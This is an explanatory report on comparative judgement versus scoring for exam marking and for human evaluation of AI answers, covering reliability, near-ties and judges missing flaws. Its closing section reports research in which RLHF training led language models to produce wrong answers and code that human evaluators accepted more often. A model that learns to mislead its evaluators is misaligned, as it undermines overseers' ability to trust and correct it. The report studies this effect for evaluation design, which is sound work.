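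Giving each essay three levels-only scores would take about 150 hours of examiner time, roughly the same as one detailed mark, and have a predictive value of 0.71. Five comparisons per essay would take about as long, but with a predictive value between 0.61 and 0.66. Comparison needed ten judgments per essay and 304 hours to reach 0.71. A single levels-only score predicted almost exactly as well as a single detailed mark and took about a third of the time, so the finer marks within each level seem to have added very little.

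Software recorded the times for the new methods, but examiners worked at very different speeds. One typically compared a pair in under 40 seconds, while another took about six and a half minutes, so a different group of examiners might have produced different averages. The times also leave out training and the checking of examiners' work, which might add more time to scoring than to comparison. None of the differences in predictive value between the three new methods was statistically significant, partly because each method was used on different essays. Only levels-only marking with at least three scores, and comparison with the full 18.7 judgments, did significantly better than detailed marking. The other essay, which served as the yardstick, had a detailed mark that could have favoured scoring, but the predictive value of comparison did not change when the researchers had that essay judged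 by comparison instead.

Choosing between these methods by their reliability figures could easily lead to the wrong choice. Three packs of rank ordering had a reliability of 0.80 and six comparisons only 0.58, yet the comparisons predicted better (0.66 against 0.58), and the difference between the two sets of essays would not fully explain that gap. The reliability figures are also not all calculated the same way. For comparison and ranking, reliability is the share of variation in the fitted quality values that is not estimation error. The scale for these values can stretch the distance between the best and worst essays, which changes that share. For levels-only marking, Walland and Benton split the variation in the scores themselves between essays, markers and leftover error. They had no reliability data for the detailed marks, so they took a range of 0.61 to 0.73 from earlier research.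 Reliability is useful for deciding whether more judgments of the same kind would help, but it cannot show that one kind of judgment is better than another, especially with adaptive pairing, which inflates the figure.

### Trials that favour comparison

Other researchers have reported much stronger results for CJ. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, a study of essays by learners of English, summarizes several. Steedle and Ferrara (2016) found a reliability of about 0.89 for argumentative essays by American high school students, and a correlation of about 0.66 with rubric scores. In a series of studies on school writing, Heldsinger, Humphry and their colleagues reported reliabilities above 0.95 and correlations with rubric scores of 0.90 or more. Wheadon and colleagues (2020) applied CJ to more than 55,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils in the UK and found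 average reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.91, depending on the year group.

These results show that CJ works on a large scale and rewards much the same qualities as a rubric, but they are weaker evidence that it works better. High reliability after many judgments would also follow from Benton and Gallacher's explanation, and a correlation of 0.90 with rubric scores means the two methods put the essays in almost the same order. Steedle and Ferrara found that comparison predicted other results better than marking did, but the advantage was about as large as the one Benton and Gallacher found and then largely reproduced with extra markers and scaling.

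The case for comparison is stronger when the judges are not trained examiners. Jones and Alcock (2014) had 193 mathematics undergraduates compare one another's answers to a calculus test without marking criteria. The resulting scale correlated 0.77 with one produced by 20 expert mathematicians. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon tested whether comparison was responsible for this agreement. They had 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 at three schools judge 24 answers to a question about fractions. They randomly assigned 76 pupils to choose which of two answers showed the better understanding of fractions, and the other 81 to rate single answers on a slider from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better").

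Pupils who compared answers produced nearly the same scale at each school, with an average correlation of 0.86 between schools, while the average for pupils who used the slider was −0.02. The comparison scale correlated 0.85 with experts' comparisons, and the slider ratings correlated 0.07 with an expert's ratings.

Differences in severity can hardly explain such a poor result on their own. Each answer had about 25 ratings from each school, and averaging that many should remove most of the differences between lenient and harsh pupils. The individual ratings must have contained very little information about quality. The slider itself was usable, since the expert's ratings correlated 0.70 with a scale that eight experts had made by comparison. Students can also give sensible overall marks in other settings. Jones and Wheadon cite a review by Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) of 17 studies in which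 students marked one another's work without criteria, and the students' marks correlated 0.72 on average with their tutors' marks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against giving inexperienced judges a 101-point scale with no description of what the points mean, but weaker evidence against scoring in general. The researchers did not intend the slider as a stand-in for a rubric.

### Scoring against benchmark essays

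Benchmark rating combines comparison and scoring. Judges compare each essay with a few fixed examples whose scores they already know, then place it on the same scale. This applies Goffin and Olson's finding that ratings improve when the question specifies what raters should compare against.

Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, tried it with 36 Dutch undergraduates who had no training in the task. They rated persuasive letters that 34 primary school pupils had written to two fictional companies. One group gave each letter an overall score from 1 to 10, with some criteria in mind. Another used a checklist of 15 features, such as whether the letter had a formal greeting. A third group had five example letters worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, with a note on why each belonged there. The researchers then estimated how much of the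 variation in scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Overall score | Checklist | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between pupils | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Differences between raters' average scores | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Pupils doing better on one letter than the other | 10% | 27% | 18% |
| Differences between the two tasks | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Everything else, including error | 26% | 37% | 35% |

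The second row shows rater severity, which accounted for over a third of the variation when raters gave an overall score and much less when they had benchmarks. The checklist reduced the effect of severity just as well, but with it a pupil's result depended more on which letter the raters saw. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that measuring a pupil's writing dependably would take four letters and two raters with benchmarks, and at least three raters with either of the other methods.

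Benchmarks did not clearly help raters put the letters in the right order. On a measure that ignores rater severity, the reliability of a single rater with benchmarks was 0.64 for one letter and 0.48 for the other, compared with 0.48 and 0.60 for overall scores. None of the differences was significant. Benchmarks therefore helped mainly by getting raters to agree on the level of the scores, which pairwise judgments cannot show.

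In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) later tested benchmark rating against CJ, using 183 texts in which Belgian primary school pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Two undergraduates rated all the texts against five benchmarks, and the average of their ratings, adjusted for severity, had a reliability of 0.91. Six others with similar training compared the texts in pairs, about 15 times per text, and reached 0.82. Six more who compared without training reached 0.79. Each person worked for about four hours, so the benchmark ratings took roughly 8 hours and each set of comparisons about 24. The reliability figures again come from different formulas, but the trained judges' scale correlated 0.87 with the benchmark ratings, so the extra 16 hours did not produce a very different order.

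Comparison spread the texts out more evenly, whereas the benchmark raters put many near the middle of the scale. Benchmarks also take time and expertise to prepare. In a second study with ten raters, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh found that a set of benchmarks worked equally well for letters of the same kind on another topic. Agreement was lower for a different kind of letter, although the drop was statistically significant for only one of the two sets they tried. An AI developer might reuse benchmark answers for similar requests, such as summaries of news articles, but would probably need new ones for code. To save effort, the developer could run a comparative judgment exercise on a small sample, choose benchmarks from the resulting scale and have individual raters score everything else against them.

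### When to compare and when to score

An exam board has to place hundreds of essays on one scale, so it must compare each essay with many others. A developer collecting preferences for training has an easier task, because they often have just two answers to the same request and only need to know which is better. One comparison addresses that directly. The extra work that comparison took in the marking trials is most relevant to developers who rank many answers or systems against each other. The evidence that people judge no better when they see two essays side by side applies to both tasks.

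Comparison is most attractive when nobody has a workable rubric. Good solutions to an open-ended mathematics problem, or good responses to the varied requests people send to a chatbot, may take too many forms for anyone writing a mark scheme to anticipate. Levels-only marking did well partly because it simplified a mark scheme the examiners already knew, and a newly written scale might not work as smoothly.

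The experiment with the slider suggests that comparison also has an advantage when judges lack training. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* describes how researchers scored essays from a large collection of learners' English. They recruited volunteer judges through mailing lists and social media, and the comparisons still produced a reliable scale. For rubric scoring, they used raters with at least five years' experience and gave them a two-hour refresher, but then had to drop 67 of 500 essays because their scores did not fit the statistical model. This advantage may not fully extend to exam marking, as Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, notes concerns that comparison may work less well for novice examiners.

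Uneven severity among judges favors comparison only if the developer cannot correct for it in other ways. Scaling, which estimates each judge's severity and subtracts it, works if each judge scores many randomly assigned answers. Suppose one judge's scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1 point. After 75 scores, the number that each levels-only examiner gave, chance shifts the judge's average by only about 0.12 points (1/√75), so the developer can estimate the judge's severity well. After four scores, chance shifts the average by 0.5 points, which would make the correction very rough if severity itself has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the earlier example. A developer who hires many people for a few judgments each should have them compare answers, or at least have the same person score both answers.

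Comparison produces a ranking, which does not show whether work meets a standard. Where students or users need to know that, comparison has to be combined with benchmarks or a separate decision about where on the scale the standard lies. Walland points out that comparison also provides less diagnostic information than marking. Levels-only scores at least separate organisation from accuracy, although some examiners worried that even these gave too little detail. Developers trying to repair a model need such detail too, because knowing that an output lost a comparison does not tell them what was wrong with it.

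Scoring also has an advantage when answers are long. In Benton and Gallacher's data, judges got through pairs of essays at about 300 words a minute, which is close to ordinary reading speed, so they spent nearly all their time reading. In the levels-only trial, comparing took under two minutes per essay and scoring took just over three, perhaps because examiners had to consult the scale. That extra minute or so matters less as answers get longer. If a report takes 20 minutes to read and appears in ten comparisons, judges spend 200 minutes per report, while scoring it three times takes little more than an hour. With short answers, comparison can be quicker, because applying even a simple scale may take longer than reading the answer.

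A judge given a single pair of long answers has to read both, whether the developer asks for a choice or for scores. Adding two coarse scores to a choice therefore takes very little extra work, and the scores record whether either answer was any good. If a usable scale exists, the developer may as well ask for the scores along with the choice.

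## Judging near-ties: how accuracy falls, how many judgments to buy and which reliability figures to trust

The marking trials tested each method on both weak and strong essays. Judging two answers from the same model is often harder, because they may be almost equally good. Judges choose correctly less often as the difference in quality shrinks, so a developer needs many more judgments to tell which answer is better.

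### Examiners and scripts a few marks apart

When an English exam board sets its grade boundaries, senior examiners look at scripts with the marks visible. At one such meeting for an A-level history paper, they agreed that a script with 69 marks deserved an A and that one with 66 did not, a gap of three marks. For a physics paper, the gap was six marks. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, tested whether examiners could tell such scripts apart without seeing the marks.

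Gill and Bramley removed all the marks and gave the scripts to examiners who had helped to set the boundaries. Each examiner saw pairs of scripts that were 2 to 16 marks apart, and never saw the same script twice. For every pair, the examiner graded both scripts, chose the better one, and said how confident they were in the grades and in the choice. Gill and Bramley counted a grade as correct if it matched the original grade, and a choice as correct if it matched the order of the original marks.

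| Examiner's confidence | Correct grade, history | Correct grade, physics | Correct choice, history | Correct choice, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 23% | 25% | 48% | 70% |
| Fairly confident | 34% | 20% | 61% | 73% |
| Very confident | 52% | 70% | 75% | 88% |
| All judgments | 39% | 25% | 66% | 78% |

The choices look far more accurate than the grades partly because an examiner guessing at random would pick the right script of two half the time, but the right grade of six only about 17% of the time. One way to allow for this is to place each result on a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect accuracy. In history, the grades score 26% on this scale and the choices 32%, so most of the apparent advantage disappears. In physics, the grades score 10% and the choices 56%, so the advantage remains large.

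Much of that lead probably comes from severity. When the physics examiners got a grade wrong, it was usually too low. One of them graded only 11 of 180 scripts correctly but chose the better script in 78 of 90 pairs, the second-best result in the group. Nobody had told the examiners that every script had earned an A, B or C, so some may have assumed that the weakest ones deserved a D or an E. Choosing the better of two scripts doesn't require knowing where the grade boundaries lie. An examiner's grades for the two scripts might also have put them in the right order, but Gill and Bramley do not report how often this happened. Their experiment therefore shows that comparison avoids mistakes about the overall level, but not that it ranks two scripts better than a pair of scores from the same judge.

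In physics, accuracy mostly rose as the gap in marks widened. Examiners chose correctly 80% of the time at a gap of six marks and more often at wider gaps. In history, accuracy was 44% at two marks and 75% at four, then fell slowly to 60% at 12 before rising to 86% at 16. Gill and Bramley could not explain the dip. Chance may account for part of it, since the figure for 12 marks comes from at most 25 pairs and could easily be wrong by 15 points or more.

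Their most likely explanation for the difference between the subjects is that the history marks were a poorer answer key. Examiners mark long essays less consistently than short physics answers, so the original marks will more often have put two history scripts in the wrong order. If 30% of the closest pairs were in the wrong order, even a perfect judge would appear to be right only 70% of the time. The history paper also mixed three types of question, which several examiners found hard to combine into one overall judgment. History examiners were better at grading, however, possibly because marking an essay already involves the overall judgment that grading needs. A developer who tests judges on close pairs of AI answers faces the same uncertainty, because low accuracy may come from errors in the reference labels as well as from the judges.

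Examiners' confidence helped to identify doubtful choices. In Gill and Bramley's model of the physics results, each extra mark between two scripts raised the odds of a correct choice by more than a third when examiners were very confident, but by only about 5% when they were not confident. Developers could therefore ask judges how sure they are and send the doubtful pairs to more judges. They should compare each confidence rating with the same judge's other ratings, because people use such scales differently. The history examiners, for example, were generally more confident than the physics examiners, although their choices were less accurate.

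### Which comparisons feel difficult

How hard a judge finds a comparison provides similar information. In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, Van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017) had judges rate the difficulty of each comparison from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). In two exercises, 49 judges compared argumentative essays by Flemish secondary school students. In a third, 13 art teachers compared pieces from students' portfolios.

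Between 78% and 82% of the choices agreed with the final scale, which is a generous measure of accuracy because the researchers built the scale from the same choices. Judges found choices that agreed with the scale easier when the two pieces were further apart, but they found choices that went against it hard whatever the gap. At an average gap, they rated the choices that went against the scale about 0.8 to 1.2 points harder than those that agreed. But the gap and the agreement together explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in difficulty ratings, so a high rating is weak evidence that a particular choice is wrong.

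*The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* (2021) repeated the study with an eye tracker, since pupils widen with mental effort. It collected usable data from 16 secondary school teachers, who compared essays from the same collection. The paired essays were close in quality, with gaps of 0.16 to 1.39 logits and an average of 0.73, and the teachers chose the better one 63% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 67% accuracy for the average gap, so the teachers did about as well as expected.

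When the teachers chose correctly, the pupils of their eyes were slightly narrower, and narrower still when the gap was also wide, but these effects were less than 0.03 standard deviations. The link with teaching experience was much stronger. Teachers with 9.6 more years of experience had pupils 0.67 standard deviations narrower, which the researchers took as a sign that experienced teachers needed less effort. But pupils also shrink with age, and experienced teachers tend to be older, so the difference may have little to do with judging.

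### How many judgments settle a near-tie

Suppose a share p of all suitable judges would prefer the better answer. A developer wants enough judgments to show that the preference is real and not a run of luck. By the usual standards, the test should have only a 5% risk of finding a preference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of judgments needed is approximately:

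n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The numbers 0.98 and 0.84 come from those two requirements. The divisor, p − 0.5, is the distance from a coin toss, and it makes near-ties expensive:

| Quality gap, in logits | One judge is right | Majority of five is right | Two judges agree | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 79% | about 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 87% | 61% | about 35 |
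| 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 52% | about 195 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 59% | just over 50% | about 780 |

When the gap is small, halving it quadruples the number of judgments needed. A panel of five works well against occasional mistakes on clear pairs but does little for near-ties. The calculation assumes the judgments are independent, so each should come from a different person. Someone who sees the same pair ten times will probably remember their earlier choice, and will bring the same tastes each time.

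Asking judges for scores takes fewer judges than asking them to choose the better answer. For the earlier pair of answers that were 0.3 points apart, the developer needs about 63 judges if each one scores both answers, and about 98 if each one chooses between them and is right 64% of the time. With either method, a gap half as large would require about four times as many judges.

At five minutes per comparison, the pace of the history examiners in Ofqual's trial, 780 judgments would take 65 hours. That is hardly ever worthwhile for one pair of nearly equal answers, but it may be for a choice between two systems, where a small advantage will affect many users. The developer can then collect one judgment on each of 780 different requests. The same calculation applies, and the result covers many more situations than 780 judgments of a single pair would.

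### Why similar answers lower the reliability figure

A developer who ranks many answers usually relies on one reliability figure for the whole set. This figure depends on both how much the answers differ and how well people judge them.

Each comparison gives some information about an item's quality. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, measure it as p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the item wins. The more information, the smaller the error in the item's estimated quality value:

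error variance ≈ 1 / (N × average p(1 − p))

reliability ≈ spread² / (spread² + error variance)

Here N is the number of comparisons in which the item appears, and the spread is the standard deviation of the items' true quality values. If the spread is 1.5 logits and the pairs are random, p(1 − p) averages about 0.15. With 20 comparisons per item, the error variance is 1/(20 × 0.15), or 0.33, and the reliability is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.33), or 0.87.

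If the spread is only 0.5 logits, more of the pairs are close, and the average of p(1 − p) rises to about 0.22. The error variance falls slightly, to about 0.22. But the variance of the true values has fallen much further, from 2.25 to 0.25, so the reliability drops to 0.53. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Spread of true quality, in logits | 10 comparisons per item | 20 comparisons per item | 40 comparisons per item |
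|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The judges are equally good in every row. Answers from several very different models might have a spread of 1.5 logits, while repeated answers from one model might have a spread of 0.25. A developer who saw reliability fall from 0.87 to 0.23 between these two sets could wrongly conclude that the judges had become careless.

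Reliability can also be high when the order of neighbouring items is uncertain. With a spread of 1.5 logits and 20 comparisons per item, the estimated difference between two items has a standard error of about 0.83 logits. If their true gap is 0.2 logits, the scale will put them in the right order only about 60% of the time, even though its reliability is 0.87. The scale is good at separating strong answers from weak ones, and most of its items are far enough apart for that to be useful.

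A narrow spread lowers the reliability of absolute scores for the same reason. Suppose the developer has corrected for severity, and the remaining error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the answers' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single score has a reliability of about 0.74. If that standard deviation is only 0.25 points, the reliability falls to about 0.15.

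### Choosing which pairs to show

Random pairing uses some judgments on pairs with an obvious winner. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equal items, about 0.11 for items 2 logits apart and 0.02 for items 4 logits apart. Pollitt therefore introduced adaptive pairing, which matches items whose current quality estimates are similar. According to Verhavert and colleagues, its supporters claim an SSR of 0.94 or more after about 13 comparisons per item.

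The difficulty is that the early estimates depend heavily on luck. Suppose an average essay happens to win its first three comparisons. The software then matches it with other essays that have won theirs, many of which were lucky too. It wins about half of these new comparisons. Against average opponents, that would suggest average quality, but the statistical model treats these opponents as strong and so keeps the essay's estimate high. The essay rarely meets the ones that lost early, so it has little chance to lose to them and correct the mistake. The same process keeps unlucky essays at the bottom. The scale stretches, which raises the SSR:

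SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated quality values, and MSE is their average error variance. A stretched scale has a larger SD, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed in a simulation that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) then found the same inflation with real essays. One set of examiners judged adaptive pairs of the 150 GCSE essays that Benton and Gallacher later reanalysed, and another set judged random pairs.

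Adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97, and random pairing gave 0.70. To measure the inflation, the researchers also had judges compare every pair of essays in a smaller group. This removed the effect of the adaptive choices and reduced the 0.97 to 0.82. Their final analysis put the corrected figure at 0.84 and the figure for random pairs at 0.72. Adaptive pairing still looked more reliable, but the scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for another essay by each student. In Benton and Gallacher's reanalysis, the random-pair scale also predicted the students' coursework results better.

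The inflation appears in other data too. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected the original judgments from 101 CJ exercises in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. In the exercises with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the average SSR was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

Researchers have since tried to keep the efficiency of adaptive pairing without the inflation. Verhavert and colleagues first build a reference set of 140 or 200 pieces of work from semi-random pairs, then fix their quality values. They compare each new piece only with reference pieces close to its current estimate. A lucky start can still pair a new piece with work that is too strong for it, but the values of the reference pieces cannot rise with it, so it will lose those comparisons and its estimate will fall. In a real assessment and a simulation, this method took fewer comparisons than semi-random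 pairing and did not stretch the scale. An AI developer who regularly tests new versions of a model on the same requests could use a fixed set of earlier answers as the reference set.

Another solution is to choose pairs in a way that accounts for the uncertainty of the early estimates. *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) simulated such a method and found smaller standard errors than with random pairing, but the ranking was about as accurate and reliable. Unless a developer already has a reference set, random pairing is the safer choice, because it loses little and leaves the SSR easier to interpret.

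### Checking the reliability figure

Published guidelines for the number of comparisons depend on the spread of the items researchers happened to study. In a meta-analysis of 49 exercises, which Verhavert and colleagues summarise, an SSR of 0.70 took at least 14 comparisons per item and an SSR of 0.90 took 37. For an SSR of 0.70, the formula above gives 13 comparisons per item at a spread of 1 logit, which is close to the meta-analysis figure, but about 42 at 0.5 logits and about 154 at 0.25 logits. A developer with a batch of similar answers should therefore run a small trial to estimate the spread before setting the budget.

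*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) used simulated sets of 20 to 100 items, for which the true reliability was known, to examine how many comparisons it takes before the SSR is trustworthy. It recommends at least 41 comparisons per item, enough to keep the SSR from falling more than 0.10 below the true reliability in about 95% of cases. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take 72 comparisons per item. These are cautious figures, based on a small set of items with a fairly narrow spread.

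The simulations left out adaptive pairing and judges with different standards, both of which can make the SSR too high. Differences between judges matter because the error formula includes the number of comparisons but not who made them. Two judges who make 50 comparisons each can produce the same SSR as 50 judges who make two each. But if the two judges share an unusual taste, another pair might rank the items quite differently.

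A split-half check does allow for it. The analyst divides the judges at random into two groups, builds a separate scale from each group's judgments, and correlates the two scales. After repeating this about 100 times with different groups, the analyst takes the median correlation. Dividing only the judgments would let the same person's tastes influence both scales and make them look more alike.

Kinnear and colleagues calculated both figures for all 101 exercises. The SSR exceeded 0.70 in 96 of them, but the split-half correlation did so in only 68, partly because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation for the full data as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. In one unpublished exercise with nine inexperienced judges, the SSR was 0.76 and the split-half correlation was 0.26. The corrected correlation is still only 0.41, so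 the judges probably disagreed much more than the SSR indicated.

More comparisons do not necessarily produce a high SSR when people want different things. Three exercises in the collection, in which members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, had an SSR below 0.80 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. The researchers who ran the tastings noted that consumers often disagree about food. Pooling opposite tastes brings the quality values close together, as with the roast pork in Bradley and Terry's example, and extra comparisons only measure those values more precisely.

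For ordinary uses without adaptive pairing, Kinnear and colleagues consider the SSR sufficient if it reaches 0.80, rather than the usual 0.70. They recommend collecting ten times as many judgments as there are items. Each judgment involves two items, so each item appears in about 20 comparisons. The guidelines of 14, 37 and 41 also count comparisons per item. When researchers use CJ in a new way, for example with items that may be hard to judge, Kinnear and colleagues advise reporting the split-half figure as well. Long or technical AI answers are often such items.

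A split-half check still can't detect a mistake that both groups make. To find one, the developer needs an outside criterion, a measure of quality that does not come from the same judges. In Vitello and Bramley's trial, the principal examiner's marks showed that an SSR of 0.97 had brought no improvement. For code, the criterion could be a set of tests, which would quickly show that one of the date functions miscounts in 2100. For written advice, it could be a specialist's slow, careful review of a random sample. Even a rough criterion can help the developer choose between two methods of judging, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs.

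### How often people agree about AI answers

Evaluations of AI systems often report the rate at which two judges agree rather than SSR. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, without knowing whether each came from an AI model or a human professional. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time.

The same average agreement rate can arise in very different situations. Leaving ties aside, suppose every pair has the same quality gap and the experts make independent errors. They would agree 71% of the time if each chose the better piece about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71). A majority of five experts would then be right in about 96% of cases, so a few extra judgments per pair would be worth buying. But experts would also agree 71% of the time if they always agreed on 42% of the pairs and chose at random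 on the other 58%. Extra judgments would then be wasted, because the clear pairs would not need them and neither piece would be better in the rest.

To tell these situations apart, the developer can ask judges how strong each preference is and calculate agreement separately for strong and slight preferences. If nearly all the disagreements are about slight preferences, near-ties are the likely cause, and the developer can spend the money on new pairs. Strong preferences for different answers are more worrying, because the judges may want different things from an answer, or one may have found a serious flaw that the other missed.

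## Testing whether judges see the flaw, and why more votes can favour the worse answer

When two experts strongly prefer different answers because one of them found a serious flaw, asking more experts helps only if enough of them would find it too. Below a certain detection rate, a larger panel is more likely than a single judge to pick the flawed answer.

### A model of missed flaws

A simple model shows where that point lies. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. One answer in a pair is sound but plain, and the other has a hidden flaw and better presentation, like the two date functions. A judge notices the flaw with probability d, the detection rate, and then always chooses the sound answer. A judge who misses it chooses the sound answer with probability ½ − β, where β is the strength of polish bias. The chance that a judge chooses correctly is then:

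P(correct) = d + (1 − d)(½ − β)

P(correct) is below one half whenever d is less than β/(½ + β). If β is 0.1, judges who miss the flaw choose the sound answer 40% of the time, and the threshold for d is about 17%. If only one judge in ten notices the flaw, P(correct) is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%.

The resulting 46–54 split is close, but it slightly favours the flawed answer, and adding votes magnifies that disadvantage. A majority of 11 independent judges picks the sound answer 39% of the time, a majority of 101 about 21% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 1% of the time. If three judges in ten notice the flaw, the chance that a judge picks the sound answer rises to 58%, and a majority of 101 picks it about 95% of the time.

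### When averaged scores reverse the verdict

Suppose the same judges score both answers on a five-point scale. Judges who notice the flaw put the sound answer 3 points ahead on average, and judges who miss it put the polished answer 0.2 points ahead. If 10% of judges notice the flaw, the sound answer leads by an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.12 points. The average score favours the sound answer even though most judges prefer the polished one, because it reflects the size of the penalty for the flaw, which a vote count leaves out.

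The random error in each judge's score difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 points in this example. With that much error, a judge who misses the flaw still scores the sound answer higher about 40% of the time, which matches the voting model. The two formats then compare as follows:

| Detection rate | One judge chooses the sound answer | Majority of 101 chooses it | Average lead of the sound answer, in points | Average of 101 judges' scores favours it |
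|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 8% | −0.04 | 35% |
| 10% | 46% | 21% | 0.12 | 83% |
| 20% | 52% | 66% | 0.44 | over 99% |
| 30% | 58% | 95% | 0.76 | over 99% |

The two formats tend towards opposite verdicts when the detection rate is between about 6% and 17%. Below 6%, both favour the flawed answer.

The few judges who notice the flaw give very different scores from everyone else, which raises the standard deviation of the score differences from 0.8 to about 1.25 points. By the standards used earlier for near-ties, the developer needs roughly 850 judges who each score both answers to confirm a lead of 0.12 points. A developer who collected about 1,200 votes instead would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the flawed answer.

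The advantage of scores is also easily lost. At a detection rate of 10%, it disappears if judges who notice the flaw deduct less than 1.8 points for it. False alarms can also eliminate it. If one judge in 20 wrongly believes that the sound answer has an equally serious fault, that answer's average lead falls from 0.12 points to −0.02. The analyst also has to use the plain average, because the median follows the majority, who missed the flaw, and discarding outlying scores has the same drawback as removing misfitting judges.

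A developer who sees a few very low scores among many high ones can ask the judges who gave the low scores what they saw, and have a specialist check whether they are right. This is better than averaging the scores. One correct bug report about the year 2100 should outweigh any number of high scores from judges who liked the comments.

### Handwriting, blanks and assertive prose

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, measured how much irrelevant features sway examiners. They took 40 scripts from a GCSE physical education exam, marked out of 60, and made a second version of each that differed in one feature. They tidied up crossings-out and insertions in ten scripts, corrected the spelling, punctuation and grammar in another ten, and replaced some wrong answers with blanks in a third ten. Volunteers copied the remaining ten, which were hard to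 read, in clearer handwriting. None of the changes should have raised a script's mark. Ten experienced examiners then ranked the scripts in packs of four, and no examiner saw both versions of a script.

Tidier pages and better spelling made little difference (0.19 and 0.25 logits, both well within what chance could produce). Clearer handwriting raised a script's quality value by 0.93 logits, or nearly five marks, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Blank answers lowered the value by 1.04 logits, or about five marks, even though a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero. Bramley had earlier found that blanks had an effect of about two marks in chemistry scripts.

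In the Bradley–Terry model, a script 1.04 logits ahead wins about 74% of its comparisons, so the preference for wrong answers over blanks corresponds to a β of about 0.24. With a polish bias that strong, at least a third of judges would have to notice a flaw before a majority vote would reliably favour the sound answer. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten pairs of scripts.

The examiners were partly aware of the problem, as two mentioned handwriting in the survey afterwards and one reported trying to ignore it. Some of the effect may be unavoidable, since examiners cannot give credit for words they cannot read. Chambers and Cunningham note that older studies of marking, with trained examiners and detailed mark schemes, found no effect of handwriting. Scoring each part separately with a rubric may therefore offer some protection, but none of these studies tried both methods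 on the same scripts.

The results for blanks suggest that an AI system that attempts every part of a request, rightly or wrongly, will look better than one that admits it doesn't know. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a similar result in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did.

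In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers believed the cautious answers had more.

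The crowdworkers saw two answers at a time but gave each one an absolute score, so absolute scoring did not protect them from polish bias. Asking about specific errors did not fully protect them either. When the researchers included an answer to a different request, crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual. Its facts were no worse, so a poor first impression had apparently led them to report errors that weren't there. The models in this experiment, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, are long out of date, but *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also concluded that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

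### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If judges reward confident errors, training on their judgments could make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They used two reward models for this task, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbots' answers. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three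 minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. These were absolute judgments, since the evaluators saw one output at a time and said how confident they were that it was correct.

| Task | Evaluators wrong, before training | Evaluators wrong, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
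|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

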